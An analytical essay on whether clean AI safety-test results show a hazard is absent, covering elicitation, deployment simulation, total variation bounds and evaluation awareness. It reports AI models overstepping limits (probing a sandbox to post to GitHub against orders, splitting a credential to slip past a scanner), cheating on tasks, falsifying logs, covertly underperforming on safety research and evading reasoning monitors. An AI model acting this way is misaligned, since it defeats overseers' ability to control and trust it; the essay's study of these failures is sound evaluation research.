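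A model's capability is the most it can do under any method of prompting, so it doesn't depend on how often people use each method. If 999 ways of prompting a model fail and one succeeds, the model has the capability, and an attacker needs only the one that works. Testers therefore have to find a method at least as good as the best one available to the people they are worried about, but they don't have to match the proportions in which real users prompt the model.

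| | "The model cannot do this" | "The model will not do this" |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim is about | The best result that any available method can produce | How often it happens across real use |
| What testers most need | The strongest elicitation | Representative situations |
| How a clean result can mislead | Nobody tried the method that works | Nobody tested the situation where it happens |

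Realism matters less for a claim that a model cannot do something. If a model cannot find a software flaw when testers give it the relevant file, the best tools and unlimited attempts, it is unlikely to find the flaw when the same file is inside a convincing replica of a bank's network. Realism matters here mainly if it changes how hard the model tries, as it might for a model that recognises tests and holds back.

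Strong elicitation can be irrelevant to a claim about propensity. For example, the coding agent's developer could train a copy of the agent to delete files whenever it saw a warning. The copy's behaviour would be almost no evidence of what the original does for ordinary customers.

### Do tests give only a lower limit on ability?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. A completed task shows that the model can do at least that much, but when a model fails, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether a better method would have succeeded.

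CyberSecEval 2, a set of computer security tests, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of one type of software flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. As an upper limit on what the model could do, the 5% figure was too low by a factor of 20.

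Kaur's calculations support this. Suppose we compare the hypothesis that some method can get a model to produce a harmful output with the hypothesis that no method can. If a procedure has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a success, a confirmed success multiplies the odds in favour of the capability by 100. A clean result from a passive benchmark barely changes the odds, however many prompts it contains, because a model with the capability could easily have produced the same result.

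However, "under any method" is a much stronger claim than most decisions require. A developer worried about criminals needs to know only what criminals could get out of the model. If the testers have every method the criminals have, the criminals' best result cannot be better than the testers'. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this argument could work in principle. Testers could have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. The argument would then depend on security, because an attacker who stole the model could do the same. It would be more convincing for amateurs than for a national intelligence agency, whose methods are secret. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations do not meet this standard.

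Having testers who outdo human attackers does not help with an AI system that acts on its own, because the system might use abilities that no tester has brought out. For such a system, tests seem to give only a lower limit on what it can do, unless the evaluator can show that the harm requires a step the system cannot perform.

People also disagree about how much testers can learn by training a model further. If a model still fails at a task after training on good examples, that is better evidence of inability than a failed prompt. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Evan Hubinger writes that behavioural tests are probably fine for capabilities, but that judging whether a model is aligned will probably require understanding its internal workings. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, Hubinger's main worry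 about such training is that a model might deliberately interfere with its own learning. Redwood is more concerned about mundane failures. Testers may have too few examples for the training to work, or the model may do better with some inhuman strategy than by copying human demonstrations. These worries weaken the evidence from training but don't make it worthless, and testers can reduce them by using more examples and several training methods.

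Developers' published reports have often fallen well short of this. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a 2025 post, says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported strong results on tests of dangerous capabilities, usually without explaining why those results indicated safety. It also says that the companies elicited their models' abilities poorly. Redwood Research has since argued that developers present alignment assessments as more reliable than they are. These assessments mainly support claims about what a model will not do.

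### Are estimates of capability any sturdier?

The opening example may overstate how reliable estimates are, because it assumed that 95% of real situations matched the test, and evaluators rarely know how many do. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate this problem with the same figure of 60%. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, evaluators can expect a similar score on further questions from that set. But real attacks don't come from a standard set, and the model could do much better or worse at them.

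A recent estimate shows how large the uncertainty can be. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a job that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

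METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

This is a serious objection to the view that estimating a capability is easy. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a far bigger gap than the one between 57% and 62%. The larger gap comes from whether an exploit counts as a success, so a more representative set of tasks would not have closed it. Good capability estimates and claims that a hazard is absent both need sound scoring as well as realistic tasks.

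The three figures all support the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete some jobs that take a skilled person several hours, but they don't support any particular estimate. METR also claimed that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It could not base this claim of absence on the time horizons, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those are reasonable grounds for doubting a sudden leap, but they depend on assumptions about how AI progresses, not on the test's results.

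### Interpreting a clean result requires a theory

Two deliberately unrealistic systems show how much any result depends on such assumptions. The first is a look-up table that contains only perfect answers to the questions in an exam on biological weapons. It gets full marks but could not help anyone with a question outside the exam. The second system checks whether each question comes from the exam. If so, it uses a component with no knowledge of biology to answer, and otherwise it answers like an expert. It fails the exam but is dangerous everywhere else. Someone who saw only the exam answers could not tell the first system from an expert, or the second from a novice.

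Hardly anyone believes that today's models work like either system. People base this judgment on what they know about how developers train models and how models have behaved elsewhere, not on the exam results. Two evaluators who interpret that evidence differently could see the same clean result and reasonably disagree about whether the model is safe.

Showing presence and showing absence both depend on theory, since a pass and a fail can both mislead. The theory is easier for an evaluator to check when showing presence, though. A few new questions would expose the look-up table, as well as a system that recognised only the old exam. But a system that could recognise exams in general would fail the new questions too, however many there were.

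METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the meaning of a clean record depends on assumptions about what produced it. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. If future models show far fewer faults, METR says it could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection instead of becoming safer. METR thinks that a traditional pre-release test cannot settle which has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

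## How far do test results match behaviour in real use?

Developers have a record of how people used the previous model, which outside evaluators rarely see. A developer can use this record to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then release the model and count how often it does. The difference between the forecast and the count measures how well the test represented real use, which the developer would otherwise have to assume.

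### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. In the version that Williams and colleagues describe, the developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It deletes everything after each chosen message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The developer then sets a fixed grading prompt for each kind and uses a grader model to measure how often each one occurs, which gives the forecast rates. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two sets of rates.

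For example, a user may spend six messages planning a trip and then ask for the current exchange rate. The new model gets the same conversation up to that question, and the grader checks whether the model claims to have looked up a figure it made up.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about what a tool had returned. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts before looking at the outcomes. But they had improved the simulation after the model's release, so the forecasts were not strictly made in advance.

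Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. For disallowed content, Williams and colleagues could also compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. The simulation got the direction right for about 92% of changes of that size and the difficult prompts for about 54%, but these percentages are imprecise because the comparison covers only 13 changes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and, across 60 forecasts, a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale.

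These figures are less impressive than they sound, because most behaviours don't change much between releases. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation beat this naive forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the naive forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed this much.

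Some of the results for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

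In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low. It was falsely reassuring because it predicted a large fall, but the behaviour became three times as common.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. The model and the users were the same, so any gap between the replayed rate and the real one had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main cause of the simulation errors was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves customers.

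A developer can run the same check before a release by having the old model replay its own conversations. This would reveal many faults in the simulation, though not those that affect only the new model.

### Replaying an agent's work

The main experiments left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product and any conversation with a file attached, and regenerated only one reply per conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, each depending on files and services that have since changed. Developers can seldom recreate the earlier state of those files and services exactly, and running an untested agent on live systems instead could destroy somebody's data.

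Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked these aids and in 49.5% when it had them, about the rate expected from guessing.

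They also checked that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the simulation as it had in the real sessions. This is more relevant than fooling a judge, but it tests a model on sessions that the same model produced. A new model may act differently from the one in the original session, which then gives the simulated tools less information to base their responses on.

The coding agent's developer could apply this method to sessions from its previous agent. It would stop each session where a warning appeared, let the new agent choose the next command, and simulate the result. That would give it far more than 520 tasks, drawn from customers' work rather than invented by its staff.

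### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside evaluators can't usually get such records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested whether a public collection, WildChat, could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those in OpenAI's private data.

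The predictions were off by a factor of roughly 3 on average, and 95% were off by a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) or less. That is a wide margin for a safety decision, but the behaviours' rates varied over four orders of magnitude, so predictions from WildChat could still distinguish common failures from rare ones. Although the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate when tested on them as it did in real use.

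Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models on each behaviour, once by their WildChat rates and once by their rates in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to guess reasonably well which model misbehaves more in a given way, but would often be wrong about two similar models.

The predictions were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting what the model had finished. They report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of only 3.6 across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. A second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, also showed significantly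 larger errors for the six. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is less common than in a coding product, so the study provides little evidence of how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's behaviour.

### What a rate of zero means

One bad reply in 100,000 conversations is a rate of 0.001%, the lowest rate above zero that the study could measure. But if there were no bad replies, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.003% on the true rate.

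That limit applies to WildChat conversations, so a limit for real use must also allow for the error in the predictions. Multiplying by 11 gives 0.033%, or about 1 in 3,000, which would permit 3,300 incidents a day in a product with 10 million daily conversations. Even this is optimistic, because the factor of 11 comes mostly from behaviours common enough to measure. If a behaviour appears in neither WildChat nor the private sample, both measured rates are zero, but the true rates could differ by any factor as long as both are too low for the samples to detect.

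Simulations that use private data also miss rare behaviours, though their detection limit is slightly lower. OpenAI says that its simulations could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards. That would not help if the failure depends on a capability that only the new model has and that old conversations never require.

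Williams and colleagues tested one absence claim explicitly. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, or 1 in 35,000. After release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample that size and would be very unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. The claim also depends on the audit catching every new behaviour that appears ten times or more.

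There is little evidence for that assumption. The audit has been tested on only one known case, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which it found in hindsight. By the formula used earlier for scoring programs, one success in one trial gives a 95% lower limit of only 5% on the chance of detection. Calculator hacking was also unusually common in GPT-5.1, which made it easier to find.

### Agreement with synthetic audits

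Two tests can match closely even if they do not both represent real use. Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri, uses one model to simulate scenarios for the model under test and another to score the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. The scenarios are artificial and concentrate on serious hazards, such as deception and undermining oversight. Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri's ranking of models with one based on WildChat. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and a judge model marked any reply it classified as misaligned.

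Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models. This is surprising because WildChat is very different from a high-stakes audit. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two methods agree. WildChat may pick up a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how models act when the stakes are high. If so, ordinary conversations provide some evidence about rare and serious hazards. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores largely reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily to requests. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and neither ranking would provide much evidence about serious hazards.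 Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

I think the cautious explanation is more likely to account for most of the agreement, because a ranking based on 10,000 prompts can only reflect faults common enough to appear in them.

Evaluators could check this by comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for serious hazards alone. The match could also partly reflect improvement over time, because two measures will tend to rank models alike if newer models do better on both. The correlation concerns only the order of the models, so the best model in both rankings could still have a rare and dangerous fault.

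### Likeness of text and likeness of trigger

Evaluators without a record of real use sometimes measure how much test prompts resemble real ones. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from another public collection of chats, measuring similarity by shared words and by a neural network's representation of meaning. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, as Kaur points out, so the benchmarks might be much closer to what attackers write.

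Text distance is easy to compute, and a large distance is a reason to ask what the test leaves out. But a small distance doesn't show that the test contains whatever sets off the hazard. "Clear the old files from the staging server" and "clear the old files from the production server" differ by one word, and an agent that treats them alike could destroy a company's records. Conversely, a request in Finnish to upgrade a library and a request in English to free disk space have almost no words in common, yet both can require the agent to choose between finishing quickly and heeding a warning.

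In the OpenAI studies, some estimated rates were badly wrong when GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations, because the software around the model differed from that in real use, even though the users' text was real. WildChat's text was years out of date but still predicted the rates of many conversational failures to within a factor of three.

Other evaluators use a judge model to assess how realistic a test looks. Anthropic measures a "realism win rate", or how often a judge shown one test transcript and one real transcript mistakes the test for the real one. Anthropic found that tests of coding agents scored higher when the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code. The score depends on the judge as well as the test, and a judge may favour whichever transcript it reads last, so evaluators should show each pair in both orders. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares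 how often the model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real traffic. It notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

A more realistic test may also produce much the same result. When Anthropic filtered out unrealistic Petri scenarios and edited the instructions behind them, signs that its Claude models recognised the test fell by a median of 47%, but the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most of the models it tested. The removed cues may never have affected the behaviour, or the remaining cues may have been enough to sustain the effect. A realism score can't show which explanation is right, but comparing the test results with misbehaviour rates in real use could.

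### Safety factors

If a developer knows that its simulation tends to understate failures, it can correct for this by multiplying. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend this for simulations of several AI agents working together:

estimated rate in use = *p* × *n*

*p* is the failure rate in the simulation and *n* is a safety factor. They advise a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a simple setting and a larger one for a complex setting, but don't say how to choose *n*.

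A developer can justify a safety factor by checking how far past forecasts fell short. For GPT-5.4, a factor of 4 would have covered 19 of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, while the other, calculator hacking, would have needed a factor of 21. A developer that wanted to be right about 95% of the time might choose 4, if it expected its next simulation to be about as good and its next model to differ from the last by about as much. That choice would rest on only 20 behaviours from one release, which is little evidence.

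When a test result is clean, the developer has to apply any safety factor to the upper limit on the rate, because multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero. For the coding agent's 520 clean runs, a factor of 4 would raise the limit from 0.57% to 2.3%, and a factor of 21 would raise it to 12%. Both factors come from chat, so the developer would also need a reason to think they hold for agents.

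Multiplication also assumes that the hazard appears in the simulation at some reduced rate. If the hazard arises only in situations the simulation leaves out, no factor is large enough, and the developer has to add the uncovered share of use to the limit, as in the coverage inequality. Reid and colleagues warn against treating a lack of failures in simulation as evidence that there are none. They prefer to look for rare failures by disrupting the simulated system rather than by running it many times under normal conditions.

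### When the new model keeps going

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI suspended access after the model behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

This model often kept trying when it hit a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one task, it was working on a public benchmark that takes submissions on GitHub, but OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the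 scanner never received it whole.

OpenAI built new adversarial tests from incidents like these. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

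This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it gives no rates. The weeks without a serious incident are also a clean result from a sample of unknown size. OpenAI says that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, which suggests that the tests measured something relevant to real use. But tests built from incidents cover the kinds of failure that have already happened, and the next model, if it is more persistent still, may fail in ways that earlier models could not.

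The case also shows a weakness in replaying old sessions. If the previous agent gave up after ten minutes, its records contain nothing about what a more persistent agent would encounter after an hour. A simulation that regenerates one step from those records would miss the behaviour no matter how many sessions it included.

Suppose the coding agent's developer replays 100,000 warnings from its previous agent's sessions and the new agent overrides none. If the agent's true rate were 1 override per 1,000 warnings, and the simulation understated it by a factor of 21, the developer would still expect to see about five overrides, so seeing none is strong evidence against a rate that high. But if the new agent overrides warnings only after an hour of failed attempts, the expected number is zero. The developer needs to be 99% sure that a dangerous agent would have had some chance of overriding a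 warning in the test, and OpenAI's experience makes such confidence hard to justify for an agent more persistent than the last.

The evidence from real use is strongest for ordinary chat. Developers can forecast the rates of common chat failures, usually to within a factor of a few, and outsiders can use public data to judge roughly which models misbehave more. Neither the private nor the public data can show that a hazard rarer than about 1 in 100,000 is absent. For agents, the data can't yet support even a much higher upper limit on a hazard's rate, unless the developer has other reasons to believe that the old sessions contain the situations in which the new agent would fail.

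## What if the model can tell the test from real use?

An agent with evaluation awareness may recognise even a perfectly replayed session as a test. If the coding agent heeds warnings when it recognises a test and overrides them otherwise, the developer could copy a year of customers' jobs into the suite and never see the agent override a warning.

An agent that can recognise tests is a harder problem than an ordinary mismatch between test and use. Suppose the suite contains no jobs in Finnish. The developer has no special reason to think the agent is dangerous in Finnish, and can add some Finnish jobs to find out. But every added job is also a test. If every job carries signs of testing and the agent's behaviour depends on them, the suite leaves nearly 100% of real use uncovered, whatever the jobs are about.

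A dangerous agent of this kind always passes the test, so it counts towards *m*, the probability that a dangerous agent has no chance of failing. The developer needed to keep *m* to 1% or less. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous agent would behave this way, a clean result can cut the odds of danger by at most a factor of ten.

### A limit based on what the model sees

How much can an agent's behaviour differ between the two settings? Let *x* be everything the agent has read and written by the time it decides whether to obey a warning. Let *T(x)* be the probability of *x* in the test, *U(x)* its probability in use, and *h(x)* the chance that the agent then overrides the warning. The same agent takes part in both settings, so *h* is the same in both, and

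rate in use − rate in test = Σ [*U(x)* − *T(x)*] × *h(x)*.

The difference is largest if the agent always overrides when *x* is more likely in use than in the test, and never does so otherwise. It then equals a quantity called the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |*U(x)* − *T(x)*|

TV is 0 if the agent sees exactly the same mix of things in both settings, and 1 if nothing it sees in one could appear in the other. For any agent,

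|rate in use − rate in test| ≤ TV.

Evaluators can estimate a minimum for TV by writing a program that sorts transcripts into tests and real jobs. If the program gets equal numbers of both, the best accuracy any program can reach is 50% + TV/2, so if a program is right 55% of the time, TV is at least 0.10. Adding that to the 0.57% limit from the 520 clean runs raises the limit on the override rate in use to 10.6%, and a more accurate program would raise it further.

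To carry a clean test result over to real use with an allowance of only 1 in 10,000, the developer would need the total variation distance (TV) between test and real transcripts to be at most 0.0001. Even the best possible program for telling the two apart could then be right at most 50.005% of the time. The developer would need about 270 million transcripts just to confirm that one program does no better than this, and a better program might still tell them apart. By comparison, about 30,000 clean trials in real use would support the same limit directly.

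An agent that is poor at recognising tests can still be dangerous. Suppose it can identify one real job in a hundred with certainty, perhaps because that customer's system contains something no tester would have built, but can't distinguish the rest from tests. If it calls everything else a test, it is right 50.5% of the time on an equal mix of tests and real jobs, barely better than guessing. But if it overrides every warning on the jobs it identifies, but no others, its override rate is 1% in real use and zero in the test.

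All of this describes the worst case. An agent can tell Python from Java perfectly and heed warnings equally well in both, and it might likewise recognise every test without acting any differently. The limit can take this into account:

|rate in use − rate in test| ≤ TV × (highest *h* − lowest *h*).

If the agent's chance of overriding never varies by more than one percentage point, whatever it sees, the two rates can't differ by more than one point, even when TV is 1. A developer who relies on this bound has to show that the agent's behaviour is nearly constant, which for a limit of 1 in 10,000 is about as hard as the original problem. The bound is more useful for larger risks, because evaluators can study separately how well models recognise tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do.

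### How well do models recognise tests?

In 2025, Needham and colleagues ran an early large experiment on whether models can tell tests from real use, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use and between chat and agentic work, and asked nine models which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agentic transcripts. In chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and human reviewers scored 0.81. The human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agentic transcripts, so a careful reader could almost always tell which of those were tests.

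The 0.95 figure implies a total variation distance of at least 0.68 between the experiment's test and real transcripts, whether it is an accuracy or the chance of ranking a random test transcript above a random real one. A developer's own test suite might be closer than that to its customers' work. The models were also asked outright whether they were being tested, and some took the question itself as a sign that they were.

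All the models guessed "test" too often, so an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well in some real use. But the danger comes from the cases a model judges to be real, and it can be right about those even if it guesses "test" too often overall.

OpenAI later found that this kind of reasoning can increase during training even when no one intends it to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor it, beyond the information in the scenario. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test, and can be wrong about what the graders want.

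The researchers studied a stretch of training that rewarded o3, an OpenAI model, for solving hard problems and included no alignment scenarios. During that training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, the model wrote this more often even though the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

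Incentives also mattered. In another test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Its reasoning about evaluation increased over training in that version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

The trend appears to have continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both results make the card's other findings harder to interpret, including that the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests.

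thezvi suspects that the model held back on biology tests. OpenAI's own high-level biology scores fell slightly, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Holding back could explain this, but so could differences between the tests, and other outside evaluators reported mixed results. If an evaluator can't tell these explanations apart, a low score is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

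A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic examines its models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This also matters for ordinary users, because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

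cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how recognition changed those choices. A model that recognised a test might have behaved better, behaved worse, or picked a different way of being honest. The 43% figure can't settle which, so readers don't know whether to adjust Anthropic's other alignment results up or down.

### Recognition can push behaviour either way

The usual fear is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. There is some evidence of an effect. In 2025, researchers intervened on the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to recognise tests. The metagaming study cites work on that model and on o3 as showing that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

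The same study, however, found that misaligned actions did not consistently rise or fall as models reasoned more about oversight. In a test of whether o3 would hide power-seeking answers from a safety board, this reasoning increased during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. OpenAI then compared this version with the released model, which had also had alignment training. In the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% of samples in the earlier version to 54.5% in the released model, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

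In another test, which pressed the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. But OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to be honest or to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight. Either would produce the same score on this test, but they might lead to very different behaviour in use.

Some models behave worse when they can tell they are being tested. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model hacked and cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue". The researchers could get it to do those things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. A test labeled as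 such would have made this model look more dangerous than it was for ordinary users.

Behaviour can also depend on what a task appears to be for. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety description and 16% under the other, according to the OpenAI result quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the real sessions where OpenAI researchers had first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. One OpenAI researcher thinks the model may have found the tasks suspicious and been unwilling to refuse openly. Whatever the cause, a monitor looking for the words "this is a test" would have missed the underperformance.

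### OpenAI's test of heeded warnings

The study closest to the coding agent's situation is Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), which examines long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. It compares six models' success rates in a safety test with their success rates in comparable real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test was "Respecting Warnings" and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists the test, so OpenAI uses it in its published assessments.

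All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect models to do better in the test.

The models' written reasoning offers a partial explanation. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real-use cases. But success depended heavily on what the models thought the test was for. According to Infobae, they succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

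This mistake is understandable because a warning in a tool's output looks a lot like an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent that expects such a trick may conclude that a good agent would ignore the text and carry on, which the test counts as a failure. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps.

Those figures show only a correlation. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they changed what the models were told. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success substantially, in opposite directions. They conclude that recognising a test does not necessarily change behaviour, but that beliefs about the test's objective can.

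The first half of that conclusion is less secure than the second. A finding of "no significant change" doesn't rule out an effect, as the biology trial showed. The models also already suspected a test in most cases, so announcing one added little information. A stronger experiment would remove the models' suspicion and measure whether their behaviour changed. As for the second half, telling an agent that the test is about respecting warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. The experiment shows that beliefs about what is being tested can change the success rate substantially, but not that they explain the whole gap.

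Another possible explanation for the gap is that the test cases were harder. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately. Real warnings may come with more context or concern something more obviously important. If so, part of the gap comes from these differences and would remain even if the models never suspected a test. Infobae also reports that Hsu and Arnesen consider six models a limited sample.

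The study still helps measure how much test and use differ. Every model mentioned being tested in at least 57.0% of test cases and at most 23.5% of real ones, a difference of at least 33.5 points. With equal numbers of test and real cases, someone who guessed "test" whenever a model's reasoning mentioned being tested would be right about 67% of the time. TV is therefore at least about 0.34 for these models. Even if one of them had passed 520 such tests without an override, we couldn't rule out from TV alone that it would override about a third of warnings in use.

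The test could still help a customer choose between two agents, even though its absolute rates were far from those in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the test tended to do better in real use too.

### Why a test that errs towards alarm doesn't certify safety

If tests make agents look worse than they are, a developer might infer that an agent that passes is even safer in real use. The same reasoning applies to a test that is harder than reality, and it works only if the test overstates the hazard for this particular agent.

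Hsu and Arnesen's models looked worse largely when they mistook the purpose of the test. An agent that heeds all 520 warnings probably hasn't made that mistake often. It may have worked out each time that the test was about heeding warnings, and the experiment suggests that this belief raises the success rate. So the test is least likely to overstate the hazard in agents that pass, and may understate it instead.

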